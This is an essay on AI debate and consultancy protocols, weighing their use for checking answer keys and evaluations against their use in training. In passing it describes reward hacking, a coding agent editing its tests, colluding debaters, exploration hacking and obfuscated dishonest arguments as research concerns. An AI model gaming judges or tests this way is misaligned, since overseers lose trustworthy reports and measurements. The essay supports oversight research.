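# Using AI Debate and Consultancy to Check Evaluations and Labels Instead of to Train Models

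## How debate and consultancy work, and how measuring differs from training

Debate and consultancy are ways for a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, to reach a verdict on a question the judge could not settle alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Both belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot reliably check. Most of that research has aimed at training, where the verdict becomes a reward that the system learns from. People can also use a verdict as a measurement, to correct an entry in a benchmark's answer key (the reference answers used to score models) or to grade a model's work, without changing the model.

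Suppose a chemistry test asks how many signals the carbon-13 NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) spectrum of cis-1,2-dimethylcyclohexane shows at room temperature, and the two candidate answers are four and eight. NMR gives one signal for each distinct surrounding in which a carbon atom sits. Six of the molecule's eight carbons form a ring, and the other two are attached to neighbouring ring positions on the same face. The right answer is four, because at room temperature the ring flips rapidly between two puckered shapes, each flip swaps the roles of the two attached carbons, and the spectrometer records only the average. The argument for eight accurately describes a single puckered shape, in which one attached carbon points along the ring's axis and the other points outward, so that no two of the eight carbons have the same surroundings, but it leaves out the flipping.

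A judge who has never heard of ring flips cannot work out that the answer is four and will struggle to fault the argument for eight, whose only flaw is an omission. Given just the question and the two candidate answers, this judge more or less guesses. This is the baseline that any protocol must beat to be worth running. Researchers call it the naive judge or direct question-answering, though "unaided judge" is a plainer name.

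### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a game between two agents:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

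On the chemistry question, one agent answers eight and describes the ring as frozen. The other answers four and points out that the ring flips. The first agent must now either deny that the ring flips, which the judge can look up, or claim that it flips too slowly to matter, which depends on a single rate. The debate has reduced the original question, which the judge could not answer, to a narrower one that the judge can. Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, an agent's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth.

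"AI safety via debate" also gives a mathematical reason to expect that debate can help a weak judge settle hard questions. It models the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which is how theorists formalize "quickly". Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent can give H a proposed solution x to a question q, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". With polynomially many alternating rounds and perfect play on both sides, H can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

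Counting the primes below a very large number shows how debate works. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is false, her figure for one of the halves must also be false, and Bob names that half. They keep dividing until they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies, because neither people nor trained networks play perfectly. They ran one small experiment, in which two agents argued over which digit an image showed. Each agent revealed a few pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else, and the classifier's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

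In the 2018 game each agent picks its own answer, but in most experiments since, the researchers have picked one correct and one incorrect answer and assigned them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge first stated a probability for each answer, the debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then all three took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge placed on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This rewards the judge for giving honest probabilities and for stopping once another round would add little. Each debater scored log₂ of the final probability placed on the answer they defended. Khan, Hughes and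 colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, fixed the length at three rounds, and had both debaters write each round simultaneously. They also showed AI judges every transcript twice, with the speakers' order swapped, because those judges tended to favour an answer based on its position in the transcript.

Open versions of debate give the models some choice over what they argue. In the open debate of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, and the opponent takes the other side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further by letting a critic either attack a proposer's solution or agree with it. This freedom matters for checking answer keys,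 where most entries are hopefully correct. An assigned debate produces a case against every correct entry, even those both debaters would accept, and each case could lead the procedure to report a correct entry as wrong, which is called a false flag.

### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. The judge questions a single adviser, who argues for an answer chosen at random and is therefore right half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text either way. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. An adviser assigned "eight"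 will describe the puckered ring accurately, and there is no opposing debater to point out that the ring flips. The judge can ask whether anything might make two of the carbons equivalent, but would need to have worked out most of the chemistry already to think of that question.

This is the usual arrangement outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. However, the model has normally picked the answer itself. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) gave that version its name and argued that researchers should prefer it as a baseline. The argument assumes that the adviser has been trained with rewards for convincing the judge. If the truth is easier to argue for than the falsehood, such an adviser will choose the truth, even if it has aims of its own.

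One of the researchers behind the assigned experiments defended the coin flip in a reply to Roger. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 90% of the time, without supervising anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes the same point with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the model. OpenTrust would score very well with current models on easy problems. So an assigned consultancy shows whether the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one, while an open consultancy shows how often the final verdict would be right with a particular adviser. Someone correcting an answer key wants the open figure, but also needs the assigned one to know what will happen on the questions the adviser gets wrong.

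Double consultancy lies between consultancy and debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave the judge two one-sided cases together, one for each answer, written by advisers who never saw each other's arguments. The judge reads about both the puckered ring and the flipping ring, but has to notice without help that the flip undoes the case for eight. Any further gain from a full debate must come from the debaters refuting each other, so an evaluator can compare the two methods to see whether the exchange is worth adding. Arnesen and colleagues also tried an "ensembled" form that averages the verdicts of two separate consultancies.

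The choice of baseline matters. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. When the judge can see the whole problem, the unaided judge is a harder baseline to beat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

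### Testing a protocol against people who know

Testing whether a protocol works requires someone who knows the right answers, but a judge who already knows them doesn't need help. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability falls between that of a less able group of people and that of experts. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and only at the end do the experts judge whether it succeeded. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in only English or only French supervise a model translating between the two languages, and the results are compared with what bilingual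 people produce.

The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are satisfied with the results. In the outer loop, the experts inspect those results, and the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that succeeds the first time the inner loop is run, because no one will be able to inspect the results when a task is beyond every human expert.

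Bowman and colleagues replaced the live experts with an existing dataset's labels, and almost everyone since has done the same. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but it assumes that the labels are right. If the answer key wrongly gives eight for the chemistry question, a protocol that leads its judge to the correct answer, four, loses a point. An experiment meant to check the key itself can't rely on those labels, so experts have to judge at least a sample of the items. Label errors are a practical concern, since Elasky and colleagues report that most of the benchmarks they surveyed for their experiment were either too easy for current models or noisily labelled.

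Experiments also differ in whether the judge lacks information or ability. Under an information gap, the debaters have a text that the judge has not read. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, revealing at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Because the stories were invented, the judges could not rely on general knowledge. Under a capability gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well or knows less. Kenton and colleagues studied this gap with mathematics and logic tasks, and Carro and colleagues studied it by having the model Claude Opus 4.5 debate with lay people and weaker models as judges. In a further variation, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

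The chemistry question can be posed with either gap between the debaters and the judge. If the debaters have a recording of the actual spectrum, one genuine excerpt showing four peaks settles the question. If there is no recording, the judge has to work out whether the reasoning about ring flips holds. Disputes about expert-written answer keys look mostly like the second case, although the scientific literature often supplies something to quote. Debate has succeeded most clearly when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, so those results are weaker evidence about answer keys than they seem from the numbers alone.

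### Where the verdict goes

In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded each speech according to how confident they expected the judge to be in the speaker's side at the end of the debate, then adjusted the model to make highly rewarded speeches more likely. Irving and colleagues note that nobody needs to hold the debate once training is over, and the system can simply state its answer at step 2 and stop.

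In label verification, the verdict determines what a dataset should contain. *VeRA* (2026), a project that generates additional reasoning problems, ran debates over 195 candidate answers to 58 problems to decide which to keep, using up to 25 model calls per candidate. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models write mathematics problems for one another, can replace a reference answer. When a solver's answer differs from the reference answer given by the model that wrote the problem, a verifier model reads all the candidate answers and their reasoning. It discards the problem if there is no unique solution, and otherwise makes the answer it judges correct the new reference. The verifier resembles a double consultancy judge, except that the solvers were trying to solve the problem rather than persuade a judge.

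In evaluation, the verdict becomes part of a score. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models on mathematics problems without relying on an answer key. One model answers, and another may submit a critique claiming that the answer contains a specific error. The critic must attach a witness, which is evidence, such as a counterexample, that a judge can check without checking the whole answer. A panel of models rules on the critique, and people decide when the panel is not unanimous. An answer that survives counts as a win for the model that gave it, and wins and losses determine the ranking. A critic may also object that the question is defective. That objection would succeed if the chemistry question had not mentioned temperature, because a sufficiently cold sample does show eight signals.

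| Use | Verdict on the chemistry question | Where the verdict goes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The judge puts 80% on "four" | A reward for the debater who argued for four | The model |
| Label verification | The judge rules for four, and the key says eight | A corrected entry in the key | The dataset |
| Evaluation | The judge upholds a critique of a model's answer, "eight" | A loss in that model's score | The reported result |

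What counts as a good protocol depends on whether the verdicts are used for training or for measuring. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy, the usual measure, is the wrong one for alignment. They propose the difference between the log-probabilities the judge gives to an agent arguing for the truth and to one arguing for the falsehood, since that difference is the agent's incentive to be honest. This is a good argument for training, but somebody repairing an answer key has no agent to motivate and mostly needs the verdicts to be right. The consequences of errors also differ. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer merely withholds a reward. In an answer key, rejecting a right answer can replace it with a wrong one, which then counts against every model that takes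 the test.

The boundary between the two uses is not sharp, because labels checked for measurement can later be used for training. If a developer takes the corrected chemistry question and trains a model to answer four, the judge's verdict has indirectly become a training signal. Bowman and colleagues say that the answers a human and a model reach together could probably be used to update the model. Elasky and colleagues describe their judge's verdicts as reward labels throughout but did not train any model on them, so their results are relevant to both uses.

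Training on a stored set of labels still differs from debate training in one way. It passes the judge's mistakes on to the model, but those mistakes don't change once training starts. In debate training, the judge keeps ruling while the debaters improve, so the debaters can learn which bad arguments the judge accepts and produce more of them. The same feedback is supposed to make them honest, and Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged.

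## The case for using the protocols to measure

Nobody appears to have set out the whole argument for measurement in one place. Its premises come from several groups of researchers, some of whom would rather use debate for training. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. A measurement needs far fewer judgments than a training run.
2. Expert-written answer keys become less reliable as questions get harder.
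3. In a measurement, nobody is optimising a model against the judge's verdicts, so models exploit the judge's weaknesses less.
4. People can re-read a transcript, appeal the verdict, and run the debate again with stronger critics.
5. Decisions about releasing AI systems, and about their safety, rest on measurements, so better measurements have value even if training never changes.

### Fewer judgments

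An evaluator can estimate how often a model is wrong by judging a random sample of its answers. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many answers the model gives in total. If the judgments are correct, a sample of 400 answers is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Training, by contrast, needs more judgments for as long as the model is learning from them.

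Jan Leike relies on this difference in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay written at OpenAI. Leike considers training a strong model on labels from weaker supervisors and hoping that it generalises correctly to questions nobody can grade. Leike calls this a "leap of faith" but adds that people might still check the generalisation "in some rare cases using extremely expensive evaluation procedures". A procedure that is too expensive to run on every training example may therefore be practical as a spot check. For training, Michael (2024) estimates in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that competitive debate would take as much investment as developers already put into RLHF. The estimate dates from October 2024, when models were poor judges and debaters, and better models have since reduced the investment needed for both uses.

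Sampling saves less for some measurements. A sample of four hundred answers will usually miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand, and safety evaluators often care most about failures that rare. Repairing an answer key requires a verdict on every disputed entry, so sampling doesn't help there either.

### Unreliable answer keys and the post-comprehension regime

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably experts label difficult material by asking PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed six questions from areas in which they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a genuine sentence. The specialists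 knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, yet they got only 60.8% of them right.

The researchers modelled the planted errors on realistic failures but deliberately made them common, so this doesn't mean that two-fifths of a typical answer key is wrong. It does suggest that expertise and motivation are not enough when a single claim can take hours to check. The usual remedy is to ask more experts, but Huang and colleagues think this is impractical for such reports because few people share a specialism closely enough. Experts who share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong answer.

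*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that specialists' fields narrow as tasks get harder, so there may be nobody who can answer a question that crosses several fields. A cardiologist might still be able to rule out one of four possible diagnoses, and the paper estimates a model's accuracy from judgments of this kind. In the simplest case, the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. A model that answers wrongly then picks the ruled-out option a third of the time, so a model that picks it on 10% of questions is wrong on about 30%. This supports the second premise, but the method is also an easier alternative to debate for anyone who wants a score and doesn't need to correct the answer key.

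Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the matter, said in July 2025 that it was developing "autoraters", language-model agents that check quality, because expert-level data was becoming more difficult. It still needed human labels to test them. *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes one test set of over 500 problems with contributors' answers, which human reviewers had marked right or wrong in a final round of review. If such reviewers are unreliable, the test can count an autorater's correct judgment as an error.

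Marro and colleagues take the second premise to its limit. They define the "post-comprehension regime" as the situation in which current ways of benchmarking can no longer measure significant improvement in the strongest models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

- **A1.** People cannot reliably write questions that test frontier models.
- **A2.** Ground truth is unavailable. A model may propose a reference answer, but people have no practical way to verify it.
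- **A3.** People cannot feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- **A4.** Difficulty labels stop meaning anything, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

The chemistry question about NMR signals would fall under A2 if no chemist could confirm that the answer is four. It would fall under A4 if chemists saw the models disagree and couldn't tell whether the question was hard or just lacked a specified temperature. Marro and colleagues address A1 by having models write the questions, and A4 by inferring difficulty from which models fail. They use critiques and witnesses to address A2 and A3, because checking one alleged error in a 50-page proof may be easy even when checking the whole proof is not.

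Their paper is unclear about whether the regime has arrived. In the abstract, it is a scenario that will follow if models keep improving, but in the introduction, people already can't reliably produce verified, challenging questions. The main evidence is how quickly models saturate mathematics benchmarks. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the AIME 2025 competition when it came out. Rapid saturation is good evidence for A1 but much weaker evidence for A2, the condition that would make an answer key untrustworthy, because a test that models soon pass can still have an accurate answer key. Marro and colleagues also checked their rankings against scores on competitions written by people, so they tested the method where ordinary answer keys still worked.

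They say that debate research on scalable oversight typically tests whether debate lets people supervise stronger systems during training or deployment, while their benchmark uses the same structure to rank models' capabilities. Ranking is easier in one respect. A supervisor needs the right verdict on a particular output because someone is about to reward it or act on it. A ranking can still be accurate despite scattered errors, provided they don't systematically favour one model, and it can leave out disputes that nobody manages to resolve.

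### Less pressure on the judge

The evidence for the third premise comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model learns from another model's verdicts. In every setup they tried, when a single model trained on a judge's verdicts about its mathematics, the judge's approval kept rising, while the model's true accuracy rose at first, soon peaked and then fell. They hypothesise that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in that source, however intelligent it is, unless something in the training prevents this. They propose adding an opponent to the training, so they support the premise but don't conclude that debate should be used for measurement.

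Some arithmetic shows why a measurement can tolerate a flawed judge. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge will accept 62% of the answers. If *a* is the model's true accuracy and *r* is the share of answers accepted, then

*r* = 0.9*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), so *a* = (*r* − 0.2) / 0.7.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 62% of a model's answers overall, an evaluator who knows those two rates can calculate the model's true accuracy as (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. If the model is then trained on the judge's verdicts, it can raise its acceptance rate by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Once the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones,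 it accepts 90% of all answers, and the formula with the original rates gives an accuracy of 100%, whatever the true accuracy is.

The correction works only while the error rates stay at the values the evaluator measured, and they can change even if no model trains against this judge. A newer model may argue better, and so get more wrong answers past the judge than the model used to estimate the 20%. Developers also select, to some extent, for models that exploit the judge's flaws when they use scores to choose which version to release, though picking the best of ten versions does this much more weakly than a training run.

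*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues against a general rule about whether to train on alignment proxies, meaning signals correlated with a model having the aims its developers intended. The essay holds that ordinary training objectives already contain many such signals, and that some are better used in training while others are better held in reserve. What developers leave out of training determines, among other things, how well they can measure alignment, so the case for reserving debate for measurement is strongest when they have few other independent checks left.

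Keeping debate out of training also has a drawback. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They think the most effective way to use debate as a check on such models is to train them to debate first and then run full debates occasionally. An evaluator who does this can no longer fully rely on the third premise, because the debaters will have practised on a judge.

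### Verdicts that people can reopen

A debate used in training is no longer needed once it has produced a reward, but people have a reason to keep the transcript of a debate used for measurement. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives today's critics may not survive future ones. They count this as an advantage because evaluators can rerun the existing questions with stronger critics and update the rankings. Correcting a score this way is much easier than undoing the effect of a mistaken reward on a trained model.

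Huang and colleagues built a benchmark around such corrections. They store each claim with a label and the reasoning behind it. To dispute a label, a model must submit evidence, and an auditor compares its case with the stored reasoning. If the new case is stronger, the label changes before anyone scores the model. The researchers number each version of the benchmark and log the changes, so that a published score refers to a specific version. Over four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much better at auditing labels than at assigning them. That is plausible, but the agents raising the disputes also became more capable from round to round, so the improvement reflects their progress as well as the experts' change of role.

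Reopening verdicts can also do harm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows that each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The same applies to an answer key. If each new round of critics wrongly overturns 3% of the correct entries still standing, and nobody reverses those mistakes, about a quarter of the correct entries will be lost after ten rounds (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). An appeals process therefore needs a way to restore entries, and critics should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

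### Decisions that rest on measurements

Marro and colleagues state the fifth premise in their impact statement, warning that being unable to measure models' performance would undermine efforts to detect new capabilities, compare systems and make informed decisions about deployment. *Calibrating alignment evals* shows how a score can mislead the people making those decisions. In its example, a model passes 97% of a safety evaluation, but its true failure rate depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches. If there are no false alarms, the true failure rate is about 3% at 99% sensitivity and 5% at 60% sensitivity, with the same published pass rate. A critic who shows the judge failures it would otherwise miss could raise the sensitivity without any change to the model.

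*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That covers both training and measurement, so it doesn't favour measurement over training. An advantage of measurement is that the maintainer of a public benchmark can run a debate over a disputed answer without any developer's cooperation. Control techniques aim to keep untrustworthy models from doing harm while they run. The same paper argues that developers can't use these techniques to determine when the risks from automated AI research have become excessive. Some form of measurement is needed for that.

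### What else would have to be true

All five premises could hold even if the protocol's verdicts were no more accurate than chance. The argument also has to assume that judges decide more accurately with the protocol than they would without it or with simpler help that uses the same resources. A critic can help only if it notices errors that the judge misses. *When does debate help a weak judge?* examined this on coding and logic tasks, chosen because programs could verify the answers. Evaluators therefore have to assume that results from questions with dependable answers carry over to questions whose answer keys are in doubt.

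How much of the protocols' intended value developers could get by using them to measure also depends on what the protocols were intended for. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish between scalable oversight as a training method that makes honesty a model's best policy and scalable oversight as a way to catch a model when it says something false or does something bad. Measurement can serve the second aim directly. It serves the first only if developers respond to a bad result by withholding the model or changing how they train it, and if they have another training method that fixes the problem.

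Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument:

| Evidence | What it tests | Result that would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of a verdict and the number each use requires | Premise 1 | Reliable verdicts cost too much even for a sample |
| Expert audits of existing benchmarks | Premise 2 | Errors are rare, or are mostly slips that a second reading would catch |
| A judge's error rates on models that did and did not train against it | Premise 3 | The error rates are similar |
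| Repeated audits of the same entries | Premise 4 | Later rounds overturn as many right entries as wrong ones |
| Records of release and safety decisions | Premise 5 | Corrected scores don't change the decisions |
| Judges' accuracy with and without the protocol | The assumption that verdicts improve | Judges do as well alone or with simpler help |

Most debate experiments belong in the last row, though they test different versions of that assumption. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules), and gave them to judges who began with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. This tests whether debate can correct a lay person's misconception, which is quite different from finding a mistake in an expert's answer key. Elasky and colleagues come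 closer to an evaluator's task, because their judge has to decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct but doesn't have to find the right answer. The debates over candidate answers in *VeRA* are closer still, but the project compared them with a single call to one judge, so the extra computation may explain the gains as much as the arguing does.

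## The case that most of the value lies in training

Many researchers who work on debate want it mainly for training. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, calls it "a family of procedures for training AIs" in an informal explanation that Stein-Perlman posted online. Shah writes that the aim is to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". A model hacks its reward when it learns to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task.

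Shah describes one such procedure, for any task in which a model turns an input into an output:

1. The model produces two outputs for the same input, such as "four" and "eight" for the NMR question.
2. Two debaters, usually copies of one model, each argue for one of the outputs.
3. A judge picks the winner.
4. Reinforcement learning gives the winning debater a reward of +1 and the losing debater −1.
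5. The two outputs, with the winner marked as better, become a preference pair. Developers use such pairs to train the model on the original task, making outputs like the winner more likely and outputs like the loser less likely.

Each verdict trains the model twice, once as a debater and once at the original task. Because the procedure assigns the sides, one debater always has to defend the worse output, so the rewards can't train debaters to say which output is better. The hope is that two debaters arguing as well as they can will bring out what the judge needs to know. If they do, the preference pairs become more reliable as the debaters improve.

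Shah mentions auditing last, saying that developers "could also" keep the trained debaters and have them debate any especially suspicious action. The ability to audit is therefore a by-product of the training.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton have the same priorities, and discard the critic once training is over. They expect developers to use existing models to judge the next generation during training, because many tasks have no automatic test of success and some attempts run to millions of tokens. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results. They mainly hope to keep models from learning general bad habits from mistaken rewards. For example, a coding agent rewarded for editing the tests it was meant to pass may learn that the ends justify the means. If developers waited until after training to audit the model, it would already have that habit.

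### Why the debaters need training

The theory of debate describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by switching alone. The honest debater should win at this equilibrium because each side has already found its best arguments and replies. A model that has only been prompted to win may be far from equilibrium, and may miss the decisive objection or give up. In the DeepMind experiments, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

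Those experiments also show how little a prompt can matter once training begins. Brown-Cohen and Kenton prompted some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both kinds behaved the same way. In another test, they told the model that wrote the solutions to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to about the same peak as a model with the normal prompt. They call this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned habit.

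A verdict can still be right when the debaters are far from equilibrium. If a prompted critic happens to mention that the ring flips, the judge can check the claim regardless of how the critic was trained. Training matters when the critic finds no flaws. That is good evidence that an answer is correct if the critic has learned to find every flaw it can, but a prompted critic may simply not have looked hard enough.

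### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters' limited computing power undermines the original theory, even if they play as well as they can. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob always knew which half of Alice's total was false. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

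Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so at least one of the claims must be false. But a debater who could reliably tell which claim is false could also factor the number, which is far harder than running the test.

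Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. They worry more about the physics questions in their experiments with human debaters, where they could build similar arguments for every question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Honest arguments can look much the same. One had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been mapped out, and the two sides' probabilities for any single step differed by at most about four percentage points.

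Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. The cost is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid this cost by giving the two sides different jobs:

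1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

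Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Those estimates are consistent with rejecting the whole claim, and whichever subclaim Alice picks, Bob's probability is likely to be off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore scores almost nothing, even though Bob never found the false subclaim.

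But Bob could give the same estimates if all 100 subclaims were true. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend on small changes in probability, a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim.

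Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when Alice has a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer, she is almost always right at any approximate equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is correct. When used to check an answer key, it would therefore wrongly flag correct entries that rest on long chains of reasoning.

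The proof also shows why a prompted estimator isn't enough. It constructs a Bob for each Alice by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so its guarantee doesn't cover an existing model that an evaluator uses as Bob. But the rewards may be hard to learn from, because an equilibrium can favour honesty by a margin too small for ordinary training to detect. With *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1/4,096.

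### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre and has learned through debate. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
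- At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above that fraction.
- A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable outcomes where it is deployed.

Without the training, a developer would have no error rate to use in the last claim. The sketch does include debate as a check, since the developers would put the agent's finished research paper through a series of debates and reject it if it lost even one. But they would first train the checker until its performance had converged.

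The hardest claim to support is that training has reached a global equilibrium. A model might avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and says it doesn't yet know how to rule it out. The sketch also covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't do much damage. The institute concluded that nobody could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques then available, so the sketch is better evidence of debate training's aims than of its results.

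### Experiments that trained the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues reported the first clear gain in a judge's accuracy from training debaters. They trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read. During training, the debater's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge didn't detectably improve its accuracy. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its own quotations.

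Replying to the opponent seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate, averaged over the stages of training. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, did as well as two-round debates. Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from letting the judge read both sides, which an evaluator can do without training debaters.

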